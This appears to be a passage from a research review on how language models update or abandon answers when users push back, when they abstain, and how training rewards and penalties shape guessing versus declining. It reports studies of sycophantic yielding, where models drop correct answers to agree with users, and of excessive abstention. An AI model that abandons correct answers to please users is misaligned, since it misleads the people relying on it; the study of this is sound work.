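In the opening example, a model that is 80% sure should keep its preference after the adviser, who is right 60% of the time, disagrees. Gemma usually switched. When a source no better than a coin toss disagreed, Gemma also reversed most answers in which it had less than 77% confidence.

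The ideal assumes that the model and its adviser are independent, but the prompt told Gemma that the adviser had learned from exactly the same dataset, so the two would probably share many mistakes. Shared mistakes still don't justify giving so much weight to a weaker adviser. Suppose one model is right 80% of the time, the other 60%, and both are right together 55% of the time instead of the 48% expected if they were independent. They then disagree on 30% of questions, and the better model is right on 83% of those, so disagreement should slightly raise the better model's confidence.

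Seeing its own answer made Gemma overconfident. With no advice, its confidence was on average 0.21 above the ideal. When it received contrary advice, this overconfidence partly offset its overreaction to the advice, leaving its confidence 0.09 too high. When the answer was hidden, contrary advice left its confidence 0.30 too low. A model can therefore seem to weigh objections fairly well only because its overconfidence offsets its overreaction. GPT-4o also made both errors.

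### How other people's choices affect human decisions

People also change their minds when others disagree, and psychologists have used the drift-diffusion model to find out how. In this model, another person's choice could move the starting point towards the option that person picked. It could bias the drift, so that later evidence seems to favour that option. It could also lower the bound, so that people settle for less evidence.

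In *Prolonged visual perceptual changes induced by short-term dyadic training* (Zhan, Chen and colleagues, 2024), 42 people judged whether a pattern looked more like spokes or rings and rated their confidence. They then saw a computer-generated choice that they believed was a partner's, viewed a second pattern of the same type, and judged again. Disagreement made people switch their judgments more often, by 29 percentage points when they had been confident and by 40 when they had not. People were more confident after switching to their partner's view than after keeping their own.

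The partner's choice affected both the starting point and the drift of the second judgment, and Zhan and colleagues attribute the effect more to the drift. People whose partners drew the line between spokes and rings in a different place moved their own line by about 10 degrees on a 90-degree scale. The 17 who returned six weeks later had kept nearly all of that shift. Politeness towards a partner is unlikely to explain a change that lasted so long in people tested alone.

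Other experiments give conflicting results about which part of the process changes. *Norm compliance affects perceptual decisions through modulation of a starting point bias* reports strong evidence that the starting point changes. *Developmental trajectory of social influence integration into perceptual decisions in children* found that advice from an adult shifted the starting point in younger children but shifted the drift in children aged 12 to 14.

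Tump, Wollny-Huttarsch and colleagues (2024), in *Earlier social information has a stronger influence on judgments*, varied when advice arrived to try to distinguish an immediate shift in the evidence from a bias in drift. People saw a square of orange and blue dots for one second, then had four seconds to think before reporting the main colour. Another person's choice appeared early or late in those four seconds. An immediate shift should have the same effect at either time, whereas a bias in drift has longer to act if the advice comes early. Early advice had more influence, even when early and late advice stayed on screen equally long. The best model combined an immediate shift with a gradual one.

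Social influence therefore seems to affect both people's starting point and their drift, in proportions that vary with the task. There is much less evidence on whether it affects the bound. Zhan and colleagues compared only the starting point and drift as ways the partner could influence people, and Tump and colleagues fixed the time at which people answered, so nobody could stop early.

A shifted starting point has less effect as more evidence comes in, while the effect of a biased drift grows the longer deliberation lasts. If a user's objection acted like a biased drift in a language model, further reasoning could make the model more certain of the user's wrong answer instead of helping it recover.

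### Repeated assertions and confident reversals

Studies of conformity in language models usually add statements from several other people or models to the prompt. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, point out that such a prompt both names speakers and repeats an answer, so either could cause the effect. They tested six open models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on seven sets of questions. After each model answered, they inserted six lines asserting whichever wrong option the model had rated most likely, then asked again. In one condition, the lines named no speaker and read only "The answer is B".

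| Inserted text | Right answers that became wrong |
|---|---|
| A request to double-check | 10.3% |
| Six neutral reminders | 19.7% |
| Wrong answer from numbered people | 57.4% |
| Wrong answer with no speaker | 66.5% |
| Wrong answer from named, chatty peers | 66.8% |
| Wrong answer from a panel of experts | 79.4% |

Most of the effect came from the repeated answer, and the expert panel added only 13 points. The models followed correct assertions about as readily as wrong ones. When the six lines gave the right answer, the models corrected 63.1% of their initial mistakes.

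Some of these changes probably came from disruption rather than persuasion, because models still abandoned the right answer in 25.7% of cases when six lines asserted it. But disruption can't explain most of the effect, because asserting an option that didn't exist changed only 15.2% of right answers. The models usually needed a real alternative to switch to.

The models also seemed to treat the assertions as evidence. In a separate test of two models, the same assertions reversed 85% to 99% of right answers when the prompt attributed them to a database, an expert or a retrieved reference. They still reversed 52.0% when the prompt called them an unrelated random string.

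When the models changed to a wrong answer, the average probability they gave it rose from 0.06 before the assertions to 0.92 after. They had initially given the right answer an average of 0.90. The new answer's probability exceeded 0.9 in 77.1% of cases, so a confidence threshold of 0.75 applied after the pushback would let at least three-quarters of these errors through. Temperature scaling can't restore the right answer because it doesn't change which option has the highest probability. Confidence before the pushback also predicted poorly which answers would change, with a median AUROC of 0.62.

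These results come from small models, but bare assertions also have a large effect on newer commercial ones. Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026), in *Talked Out of the Truth*, tested five models on questions about images, including clocks, medical slides and mathematical figures. They took questions that a model had answered correctly and added a wrong answer in one of five ways, such as a plain statement, an appeal to authority or an expression of strong conviction. They added it either to the question itself or in a second message, after the model had first answered. The table shows how often models gave the suggested wrong answer.

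| Model | Plain statement, with the question | Conviction, with the question | Average of all five, with the question | Average of all five, in a second message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 78.9% | 17.9% | 43.4% | 44.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60.4% | 14.4% | 40.1% | 51.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 30.8% | 9.7% | 17.0% | 23.6% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 66.8% | 53.3% | 59.6% | 54.5% |
| Grok 4.2 | 52.7% | 24.7% | 36.9% | 10.8% |

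A plain statement swayed all five models more than a declaration of certainty did, possibly because "I am convinced" marks the claim as the user's opinion, while a plain statement can look like part of the facts of the question. When the models could see their own first answer, Grok gave in much less often, but Claude and Gemini gave in more often, so Gemma's tendency to keep an answer it can see does not hold for models in general.

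The pressure also affected the reasoning that led to the answer. Islam and colleagues took mathematics questions on which a model had given in, restored the reasoning it had written before the pressure, and let it answer again. This recovered the right answer in 79.2% of cases. The objection seems to have biased the models' reasoning towards a different argument, rather than just changing the answer at the end. The experiment doesn't show whether this bias grows with longer reasoning.

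### "Are you sure?"

Users can push back without suggesting another answer. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (Jittham, 2026) examined whether repeated feedback makes AI agents more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to agree with a user than to follow the evidence. The models had no tools and did no planning, so the experiment tests conversations that resemble only one part of an agent's work. Six models judged whether each of 200 hotel reviews was genuine or fake. After the follow-up "Are you sure? Please reconsider your answer", GPT-4.1 changed 4.0% of its answers and DeepSeek V3 changed 11.0%, with the other four models in between.

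Jittham describes the question "Are you sure?" as having no informational content. That is true in the experiment, where it followed every answer. Elsewhere, people probably ask it more often when an answer looks wrong, and a small drop in confidence would then be reasonable. The task was also hard, with the models' initial accuracy ranging from 51.5% to 73.5%. If a model is only 52% sure, a tiny drop in confidence is enough to reverse its answer. The experiment also had no condition that simply repeated the original question, so we can't tell how many answers would have changed anyway.

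When the user said the model was wrong and named the opposite verdict, 15.5% to 34.0% of answers changed. The published figures imply that this lowered accuracy, but they conflict on how much. On a two-way question, every change either makes a right answer wrong or a wrong answer right. On average, 19.4% of answers reportedly went from right to wrong and about 6% from wrong to right, which should lower accuracy by about 13 points, but the paper reports a fall of 6.3 points.

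Models vary greatly in how they react to objections. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models by challenging their facts, explanations and advice, with objections ranging from mild doubt to "That's completely false". The models kept their claim in 65% of 32,340 replies, softened it in 18.4%, dropped it in 15.1% and replaced it with another in 1.5%. GPT-5.2 abandoned its claim in 0.8% of replies, while a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model did so in 40%. The paper cites earlier work by Laban and colleagues in which models reversed about 46% of their answers after being asked "are you sure?"

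Dropping a claim without offering another is close to abstaining, and it was ten times as common as replacing the claim with a new one. Counting only kept and changed answers would hide this difference. An apology is a poor sign that a model has dropped or replaced its claim, since 59% of the replies that apologised kept the original. Alnasser and colleagues did not record whether the original claims were right, so a low rate of abandonment might mean that a model kept correct claims or that it failed to give up wrong ones. Their human annotators also often disagreed about how far a claim had changed.

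### A model's own earlier answers

A model's earlier replies become part of the text it reads next, so they can influence it even when the user adds nothing. In the latitude experiments, seeing its first answer raised Gemma's confidence, although that answer contained no new information. To check whether Gemma was just copying, Kumaran and colleagues gave it the trivial task of picking the even number from a pair, then replaced its answer with the wrong one. Gemma gave a different answer from the one displayed in 74.5% of cases, compared with 8.8% when the displayed answer was its own, so it was still using the question.

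They also told Gemma that the visible answer to a latitude question had come from a different model. The effect disappeared: Gemma changed the answer in 33.2% of cases when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden. Gemma seems to have given extra weight to answers the prompt presented as its own.

People show a related bias. In Rollwage, Loosen and colleagues (2020), *Confidence drives a neural confirmation bias*, people judged which way dots were moving, rated their confidence, then saw more dots moving in the same direction and judged again. The second display was always helpful, so anyone who had been wrong should have used it to correct their answer. After confident decisions, people began the second judgment leaning towards their first choice, and they also processed the new evidence in a way that favoured it. Leaning towards the first choice may be reasonable because the earlier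 evidence still counts, but favouring it when processing new evidence is a bias. Brain recordings from 25 people suggested that after a confident mistake, they almost stopped taking in evidence against it.

A confident earlier answer can also stop a model from abstaining. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) collected wrong answers that four open models gave from memory to hard research questions. They then asked each question again with a set of passages. In some conditions, they also put the model's wrong answer into the conversation as its own earlier reply. One set of passages was on the right topic but did not contain the answer, so abstaining was usually the sensible response.

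Gemma 4 31B abstained on 383 questions when it had these passages and no earlier reply. When the conversation included an earlier reply stating its wrong answer ("The answer is ..."), it still abstained on 190 of them, repeated that answer on 160, gave a different wrong answer on 31, and failed to finish on two. Across all its questions, the earlier reply lowered Gemma's abstention rate by 31.9 points. It lowered gpt-oss-120b's rate by 6.7 points.

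When the passages contained the right answer, the earlier wrong reply barely reduced accuracy for three of the models, but Nemotron 3 Nano's accuracy fell from 73.2% to 57.2%. So a confident earlier mistake is most dangerous when the model has no good evidence contradicting it, which is also when the model should be most willing to abstain.

A model's confidence might also drift when the user doesn't push back. In *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models*, Harshavardhan (2026) asked three models questions and followed each with four neutral requests, such as asking the model to elaborate or explain its reasoning. By the fifth turn, average stated confidence had fallen by 3.2 percentage points in Claude Sonnet 4.6 and risen by 0.7 in GPT-5.2 and 0.1 in Gemini 3.1 Pro. Only Claude's change was statistically significant, and it came mainly from open-ended questions, where its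 confidence fell from about 87% to 78%.

This evidence is weak because each model was asked only 15 questions. The paper also reports that GPT-5.2's calibration error rose from 0.355 to 0.629. The model's confidence barely changed, so most of that rise must come from how the answers were scored, and a third of the questions had no single correct answer. The results give no reason to expect neutral follow-ups to change a model's confidence much.

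### When insistence makes models abstain

Pushback doesn't always make a model commit to an answer. In another condition, Pagadala and colleagues had the user say, "I'm certain the answer is ...", followed by the model's earlier wrong answer, and ask the model to confirm it. The researchers were studying search agents, but in this test they supplied the passages and gave the models no search tools.

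When the passages didn't contain the answer, abstaining was usually appropriate. In these cases, when a user insisted they were certain of a wrong answer, the abstention rate rose by 41.3 points in gpt-oss-120b and 21.1 points in Qwen3.5. Gemma's rate hardly changed, and Nemotron almost never abstained under any condition.

The request to confirm may explain much of this. Declining to confirm a claim is slightly different from declining to answer a question, but both count as abstention in the scoring. The condition also changed the speaker from the assistant to the user, so we can't separate the effect of insistence from the effects of the speaker and the request. A better comparison would have the user insist on the answer without asking for confirmation.

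Insistence also made gpt-oss-120b abstain when it didn't need to. With passages that contained the right answer, its abstention rate rose from 0.4% to 8.3%, and its accuracy fell from 94.9% to 82.4%. Of the 67 right answers it lost, 34 became abstentions and 19 became the user's wrong answer. Nemotron instead adopted the user's answer in 49.1% of cases, and its accuracy fell to 40.3%.

Insistence seems to have made gpt-oss-120b more willing to abstain, both when the evidence was missing and when it was present. Insistence alone should not have that effect in either case. Still, losing an answer to an abstention is less harmful than losing it to a confident error, so counting only lost answers would understate the difference between gpt-oss-120b's failures and Nemotron's.

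### The cost of resisting pushback

Models that give in too easily can be trained to keep their answers, but they may then also ignore objections that contain good evidence. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) measured both effects in four open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. When a model had answered correctly, the user suggested a wrong answer and asked if the model was sure. When it had answered wrongly, the user supplied a reference note with supporting evidence.

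Before any training, the models gave up between 17.1% and 73.6% of their right answers under pressure, on average across four test sets. They corrected between 53.7% and 64.1% of their mistakes after reading a note with evidence, but only between 40.0% and 55.6% when the user presented the same note as a personal opinion. If the models could judge the note's content, they should have corrected about as many mistakes either way.

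The researchers then trained the models on pairs of better and worse replies. One version rewarded keeping a right answer under pressure, and another added examples of correcting a mistake after seeing evidence. The table shows the changes for Llama 3.1 8B in percentage points. Lower is better for yielding and higher for correcting.

| Test set | Yielding, pressure training | Correcting, pressure training | Yielding, combined training | Correcting, combined training |
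|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | −26.6 | +0.1 | −20.8 | +11.9 |
| PopQA (facts about lesser-known subjects) | −41.9 | +9.6 | −46.9 | +13.5 |
| EX-FEVER (checking claims) | −32.9 | −53.7 | −26.4 | +0.9 |
| AQuA (mathematics) | −25.9 | −18.3 | +11.1 | +7.3 |

Training only against pressure made the model much less willing to correct its mistakes on two of the four test sets. On PopQA, it improved both resistance to pressure and willingness to correct mistakes, so the trade-off is not inevitable. Combined training avoided the loss of willingness to correct mistakes on EX-FEVER but made the model yield to pressure more on AQuA. Results for the other models were also mixed. Qwen3-8B, which initially resisted pressure best, yielded more often on every test set after training meant to prevent this.

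The measure of correction may overstate some of the loss because it counts only questions the model first got wrong. A claim-checking task has few possible verdicts, so a model that changes its verdict whenever it gets a second message will correct many mistakes without using the note. Training that stops this habit would lower the score without harming the model's use of evidence. Giving the same notes to models that had already answered correctly would help show how much of the apparent correction came from this habit.

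However, Ma and colleagues found evidence in the models' internal activity that yielding under pressure and correcting mistakes are connected. Many of the same components contributed to both behaviours, and the associated changes in activation pointed in similar directions. Adjusting the activations to reduce one behaviour therefore tends to reduce the other. Trying to separate the two directions before making the adjustment gave modest improvements on TruthfulQA, which varied between models.

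By Bayes' rule, an objection that is equally likely whether an answer is right or wrong should not change the odds that the answer is right, while a good reference note should raise or lower them substantially. Making a model react less to every objection therefore improves its response to bare insistence but worsens its response to good evidence. A successful remedy would have to help the model distinguish the two, and a test that counts only how often the model abandons right answers can't show whether the model can do this.

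### Requests for a best guess

Users usually say "just give me your best guess" before the model has answered or after it has declined. Unlike an objection, this request doesn't suggest that any particular answer is right or wrong, so the model's confidence should stay the same. Its threshold for answering should fall if the user can tolerate an error. For example, if L drops from 3 to 0.5, the threshold drops from 0.75 to 0.33. A model with a confidence of 0.6 should then answer instead of abstaining, and tell the user that it is only about 60% sure.

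Selective accuracy should fall too, because the model answers questions it is less sure about. If its stated confidence also rose, the user would no longer know that the answer was a guess.

The closest evidence comes from experiments that ask models the same questions with and without an option to abstain. In the SimpleQA experiment by Kumaran and colleagues described earlier, GPT-4o's results imply that when it had to choose one of the four options, it could correctly answer about 60% of the questions it declined when allowed to abstain. Random guessing would get 25%. The equivalent figure for the logic problems in Ling and colleagues' study was about 66%. A forced guess can therefore be useful to someone who knows how uncertain it is.

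One GPT-4o prompt left out the option to abstain, which is different from asking the model to guess. The other prompt offered that option but also urged caution, so the two differed in more than the available options. The insistence condition in Pagadala and colleagues' study did not test a request for a guess either, because the user named an answer and asked the model to confirm it.

A direct experiment would let a model decline a question, then ask for its best guess and measure its confidence before and after. For a second group of questions, the experimenter would repeat the question without asking for a guess, to show how often the model answers just because it was asked twice. If asking for a best guess only lowers the confidence the model needs before it answers, it should answer more questions while its confidence in each answer stays the same. It should still decline to give a definite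 dose for a dog of unknown weight, although it could offer one for a weight it states as an assumption.

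## How training rewards set a model's readiness to answer

Training affects how readily a model answers in general, though a user who asks for a best guess can lower the threshold for a single answer. Late in training, developers often use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts each problem several times, a program scores the attempts, and an update makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The model will learn to abstain this way only if abstaining sometimes scores better than answering.

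### Why guessing pays

A common reward for mathematics and programming is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for everything else. Errors carry no penalty (L = 0), so an answer with probability p of being right earns p on average, while abstaining earns nothing. Guessing therefore earns more on average whenever p is above zero.

Many training methods score each attempt at a problem by subtracting the average reward for a group of attempts at that problem. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, and that one of eight attempts is a lucky guess, five are wrong and two are abstentions. The average is 0.125, so the lucky guess scores +0.875 and each of the others scores −0.125. The update discourages each abstention as much as each error. If no attempt is right, all eight score zero and the update changes nothing, so the model doesn't learn to stop guessing on problems it never solves.

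### Benchmarks and the habit of guessing

Kalai and colleagues (2025) argue that benchmarks give developers the same incentive. Of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer with factual errors. If two models differ only in that one guesses where the other says "I don't know", the one that guesses will have higher accuracy. Developers who choose between versions of a model by accuracy will therefore tend to keep the version that guesses.

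This argument is about selection. In OpenAI's summary of the paper, Kalai and colleagues accept that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations (plausible but false statements). *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that the link is more direct when a benchmark also supplies the training reward, because the scoring then changes the model itself.

Kalai and colleagues trace the origin of many errors to pretraining, when a model learns to predict text, rather than to incentives for guessing. An isolated fact such as a birthday follows no pattern a model could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, they expect a pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach the model to decline these questions, but a reward for accuracy doesn't encourage it to.

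Kalai and colleagues (2026) tested a simple safeguard under different scoring rules. A model answered each SimpleQA question twice and abstained if it judged the answers inconsistent. This cut Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 71% to 61%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the safeguard. But when scoring deducted one point for each wrong answer (L = 1), the safeguard raised the model's average score from 0.43 to 0.52.

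A prompt can also reverse the earlier SimpleQA comparison, in which GPT-5 mini was less accurate than o4-mini (16.0% against 20.6%) because it abstained so often. With a prompt to guess if unsure, GPT-5 mini was more accurate (21.8% against 20.2%). Guessing gave GPT-5 mini 5.8 more right answers per 100 questions and 55.9 more wrong ones. Abstaining as often as it usually does is therefore better than guessing if a wrong answer does more than about a tenth as much harm as a right one does good.

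Stating the penalty in the prompt may not be enough to make a model abstain when it should. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, told 11 leading models that wrong answers on mathematics, medical and science questions would lose between 1 and 100 points. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time, although more than 10% of their answers were wrong. The four models in Kalai and colleagues' experiment abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but without the safeguard they still scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9. That experiment used SimpleQA, which asks for obscure facts, and a missing fact may be easier for a model to detect than a flaw in its own reasoning.

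### Are incentives the wrong explanation?

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, argue that better rewards can't eliminate hallucination. They say a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can only continue text and has no way to withhold an answer, and that its token probabilities reflect patterns in text rather than whether it knows something. They propose an external "Licensing Oracle" that checks claims against a structured store of facts and forces the model to abstain when a claim fails the check.

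But "I don't know" is also a continuation, as Ackermann and Emanuilov acknowledge. Abstention is useful as long as the model produces those words more often when it would otherwise be wrong. To do this, the model needs a signal correlated with correctness, and researchers found one in many models in the experiments described earlier.

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) rewarded Qwen3-8B for answers that were correct or openly uncertain. After training, the model declined 55.2% of the factual questions in PopQA, and its accuracy on those it answered rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. It declined 27.5% of the science questions in GPQA, and its accuracy on the rest rose from 49.4% to 60.9%. Declining questions at random would not have produced these gains.

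Ackermann and Emanuilov have a stronger case that incentives shouldn't be expected to remove every error, since more than half of the trained model's PopQA answers were still wrong. Kalai and colleagues' own example of a system that never hallucinates is a database of answers combined with a calculator, which responds "I don't know" to any other question. This resembles the Licensing Oracle, and both systems can confirm only what their stored facts cover.

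### Adding a penalty for wrong answers

Mohamadi and colleagues' remedy, Reinforced Hesitation, uses the scoring behind the break-even threshold as a training reward. The model gets 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −L for a wrong answer. They trained separate copies of a model with different values of L. The table shows results for Qwen3.5-4B on hard problems from the MATH test set, including the score per 100 problems when a wrong answer loses one point and when it loses ten.

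| Penalty in training | Right | Wrong | Score, L = 1 | Score, L = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | 77.2 | −25.4 |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.25% | 81.4 | 25.1 |
| 10 | 62.9% | 2.75% | 60.1 | 35.4 |

A penalty of 1 removed almost half the errors and lost only one right answer per 100 problems. Raising the penalty to 10 removed another 3.5 errors per 100 problems but lost 24.7 more right answers, which is worthwhile only if an error does at least seven times as much harm as a right answer does good. The model trained with a penalty of 10 abstained on 34.4% of problems.

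A smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, learned logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. Without a penalty, about 15% of its answers were wrong and it almost never abstained. With penalties of 1, 2 or 5, fewer than 2% were wrong. These versions abstained selectively, on about 5% to 10% of the easier puzzles and 60% to 95% of the harder ones.

The model trained with a penalty of 20 points per error abstained on every puzzle and scored zero. A better policy was available, because the version trained with a penalty of 10 averaged 0.559 points per puzzle when each error lost 20 points. That version had also nearly learned to always abstain. About 80 steps into training, it abstained on 97% of the easier puzzles, but by step 300 this had fallen to 10%.

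Keeping a separate model for each penalty is inconvenient, so Mohamadi and colleagues also trained one model on a mixture of penalties and stated the penalty that applied in each prompt. Raising the stated penalty from 0 to 10 increased this model's abstention rate by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 points across the separate models.

A fixed penalty for errors can also lead a model to abstain too often. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) adjusted the reward for abstaining instead of penalizing errors. Moderate rewards reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. Rewarding abstention can set the same threshold for answering as penalizing errors. *Train for Truth* gave a full point for uncertainty, which is equivalent to an unlimited penalty for errors, so that reward alone can't explain why its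 model still answered many questions.

### Combining cautious and bold models

A system can also use an abstention as a signal to try another model. Mohamadi and colleagues sent each problem to the version trained with a penalty of 10 and, if it abstained, to the versions trained with 5, 2, 1 and 0 in turn, stopping at the first answer. On MATH, this "cascade" got 90.0% of problems right with an average of 1.58 queries. Taking the most common answer from 16 runs of the version with no penalty got 91.1% right but used about ten times as many queries.

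The cascade saves computation but loses most of the caution, because its last model almost always answers. The cascade got 10.0% of problems wrong, only slightly fewer than the 11.4% for the no-penalty model alone. Stopping before the last model left 88.5% right, 6.9% wrong and 4.6% unanswered. The last model added 1.4 right answers and 3.1 wrong ones per 100 problems, which is worthwhile only if an error does less than half as much harm as a right answer does good.

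Another method is to ask the same model again whenever it abstains. On the logic puzzles, allowing up to 64 attempts raised the share the penalty-1 model got right from 77.5% to 92.5%, but wrong or badly formatted replies also rose from 3% to 7%. Each retry gives the model another chance to answer overconfidently, so anyone who needs a strict error limit can't assume that the original error rate still applies.

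### Rewarding honest confidence

A reward can also depend on the confidence a model states with its answer. A scoring rule is proper if the model gets the best expected score by stating its true chance of being right. Many plausible rules are not proper. Suppose a model that states confidence q earns q points when right and loses q when wrong. If its true chance of being right is p, its expected score is q(2p − 1), so it maximizes that score by claiming certainty whenever p is above 0.5.

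The Brier score, introduced earlier as a measure of confidence, is proper when used as a penalty. If a model has a 70% chance of being right and states 0.7, its expected penalty is

0.7 × (1 − 0.7)² + 0.3 × (0 − 0.7)² = 0.21.

If a model's answer has a 0.7 chance of being correct and its stated confidence is scored by squared error, stating 0.7 gives an expected penalty of 0.21. Claiming certainty would raise this to 0.30, and stating 0.5 would raise it to 0.25. In general, if p is the chance that the answer is correct and q is the stated confidence, the expected penalty is p(1 − p) + (q − p)², which is lowest when q equals p.

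Used alone, this penalty has a loophole. A model could give an obviously wrong answer with zero confidence and get a perfect Brier score. Kalai and colleagues make a similar point about calibration error, which is zero for a model that is always wrong and always states 0% confidence. RLCR, a training method by Damani and colleagues, closes the loophole by subtracting the Brier penalty from the usual reward for a correct answer. An honest model then expects

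p − p(1 − p) = p².

In the example, the expected reward is 0.49. Because this reward, p², rises with p, the model gains by finding the answer most likely to be right. The expected reward for trying is never negative, so the model has no incentive to stop attempting hard problems. The user or operator can choose a threshold afterwards.

Mohamadi and colleagues compared Reinforced Hesitation with a model trained in the style of RLCR on MATH. The two scored equally well when errors carried no penalty, but Reinforced Hesitation scored higher when errors were penalized, especially when the penalty was large. Training for a particular penalty may therefore produce better decisions than applying a threshold to stated confidence, although this is a single comparison by the developers of Reinforced Hesitation.

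### How a penalty can stop a weak model from learning

Penalizing wrong answers can teach a model to avoid problems it might have learned to solve. Chen and Li show how this happens when a model can escape the penalty by running out of tokens. Suppose five of eight attempts at a problem are wrong and three are unfinished. If only correct answers are rewarded, all eight score zero and the update changes nothing. If each wrong answer also loses 1 point, the average score is −0.625. Relative to that average, each unfinished attempt gets +0.625 and each wrong one gets −0.375, so the model learns to leave the problem unfinished without having seen a correct solution.

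Chen and Li's attempt-solver model reduces this process to two numbers. The model attempts a share a of problems and solves a share q of those it attempts. An attempt has an expected reward of (1 + L)q − L, and the two numbers change according to

da/dt = a(1 − a)[(1 + L)q − L]

dq/dt = κ(1 + L)aq(1 − q).

In the first equation, attempts become more common when q is above the break-even threshold and rarer when it is below. In the second, the model gets better at solving problems as long as it attempts some, but more slowly when it attempts fewer. The constant κ is how fast the model learns to solve problems relative to how fast it learns whether to attempt them. A weak model therefore keeps attempting problems only if it reaches the threshold before its attempts disappear.

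Let c be the threshold L/(1 + L), and let a₀ and q₀ be the starting values. Chen and Li prove that attempts die out exactly when q₀ is below c and

c ln(c/q₀) + (1 − c) ln((1 − c)/(1 − q₀)) ≥ −κ ln(1 − a₀).

The left side measures how far the starting success rate is from the threshold. The right side is larger when the model starts with more attempts or learns faster. With L = 1 and κ = 0.5, a model that starts below the threshold recovers only if

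a₀ > (1 − 2q₀)².

For a starting success rate of 20%, the threshold is 0.6², or 0.36, so the model must begin by attempting more than 36% of problems. If it starts by attempting 25%, its attempt rate falls toward zero and its success rate levels off at about 31%. If it starts by attempting 50%, both rates eventually approach 100%.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. Doubling κ to 1 lowers the required starting share from 36% to 20%, while raising the penalty to 3 increases it to about 75%. The model never stops attempting to answer if there is no penalty or if its success rate already exceeds the threshold. The second case suggests adding the penalty only after the model has become competent.

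The attempt-solver model leaves out selective abstention. It uses one success rate for all problems, and an AI model that recovers ends up attempting and solving everything. A real AI model may benefit from giving up on some problems while it keeps working on others. But at first it gives wrong answers both to problems beyond its ability and to those it could learn to solve with more practice, so the reward can't be used to tell them apart.

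The training histories in Mohamadi and colleagues' experiment look much like the theorem's two outcomes, with recovery at a penalty of 10 and collapse at 20. An important difference is that their setup penalized a reply that ran out of tokens half as much as a wrong answer. The model could avoid a penalty without answering by saying "I don't know", which is at least useful to the user.

Chen and Li's own comparison is harder to interpret. After 50 updates with a limit of about 4,000 tokens, Qwen3-8B trained with a penalty of 1 got 29.4% of DAPO problems right and 10.2% wrong. The untrained model with budget forcing did almost the same, while the model trained for correctness alone got 41.4% right. The penalty seemed to hold back learning, but the untrained model was already right in 73% of the answers it gave. That average is well above the 50% threshold, so the theorem would predict recovery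 if applied to it. The model's accuracy on harder problems could still have been below the threshold, or 50 updates may have been too few for it to recover.

### Solving first and abstaining later

Chen and Li's alternative is the two-step method described earlier, which trains a model for correctness alone and then uses a separate cutoff to withhold the less reliable answers. The reward still encourages guessing, but many of the guesses never reach the user. If the penalty for errors changes, an operator can change the cutoff without retraining the model.

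They also applied a separately fitted cutoff to the models trained with penalties. With L = 1 and the same error target, the correctness-trained model scored 26.8 points per 100 DAPO problems, and the model trained with a penalty of 1 scored 19.6. On the harder Omni-MATH problems, the scores were 10.8 and 8.3, and with a looser error target the gap shrank to 0.3 points. Adding an explicit option to abstain during training didn't help much either, and the model used it on only 0.6% of DAPO problems at this token limit.

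There is still a good case for training models to abstain. A cutoff needs token probabilities and labelled examples similar to users' questions, which an ordinary chat service may not have. It also applies only after the model has used its tokens on an answer. A model trained to abstain can stop early and explain what is missing, and the efficiency reward used by Tsvilodub and colleagues encouraged this behaviour. Such training matters most for unanswerable questions, where a model's confidence in its answer is often a poor guide to whether it should abstain.

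A developer could combine the two approaches by training for correctness until the model is reasonably competent, then introducing a modest penalty, and still using an adjustable cutoff for applications where errors are unusually harmful. The theorem supports that order, but neither Chen and Li nor Mohamadi and colleagues compare it with training for correctness alone and then applying a cutoff.

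### Rewards for resisting social pressure

Reinforcement learning can also reward a model for keeping its position when a user pushes back, but it is difficult to do this without teaching the model to ignore evidence. In *Pressure, What Pressure?*, Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026) built training examples that distinguish resisting pressure from ignoring evidence. Each question came with one of two passages supporting opposite answers. For a question about universal basic income, one passage reported that recipients in a trial kept working, and the other cited research predicting that people would work less. A user posing as a student, an economist or a Nobel laureate then argued for the same side whichever passage the model received.

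The researchers recorded the model's replies about each passage without pressure and used them as reference points. The reward had five parts. Three favoured staying close to the unpressured reply, following the passage, and taking a clear position when the passage contradicted the user. A fourth penalized hedging and agreement with the user's opinion. The fifth was meant to reward factual correctness in mathematics and physics, but it compared answers with the unpressured reply in the same way as the part for following the passage. If that reply was wrong, the reward could reinforce the mistake.

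The table shows the gains by type of pressure. The first two rows and the last show the share of replies in which the model kept its position, and the others show how often models yielded.

| Pressure | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed authority, factual questions | 7 | Kept position: 96.1% before, 97.2% after |
| Claimed authority, opinion questions | 7 | Kept position: 94.2% before, 96.6% after |
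| A suggested wrong answer | 5 | Yielding fell by 16 to 17 points, to between 53% and 64% |
| "Are you sure?" | 5 | Yielding fell by 0 to 4 points, from at most 6% |
| Emotional investment, opinion questions | 1 | Kept position: 93.4% before, 93.1% after |

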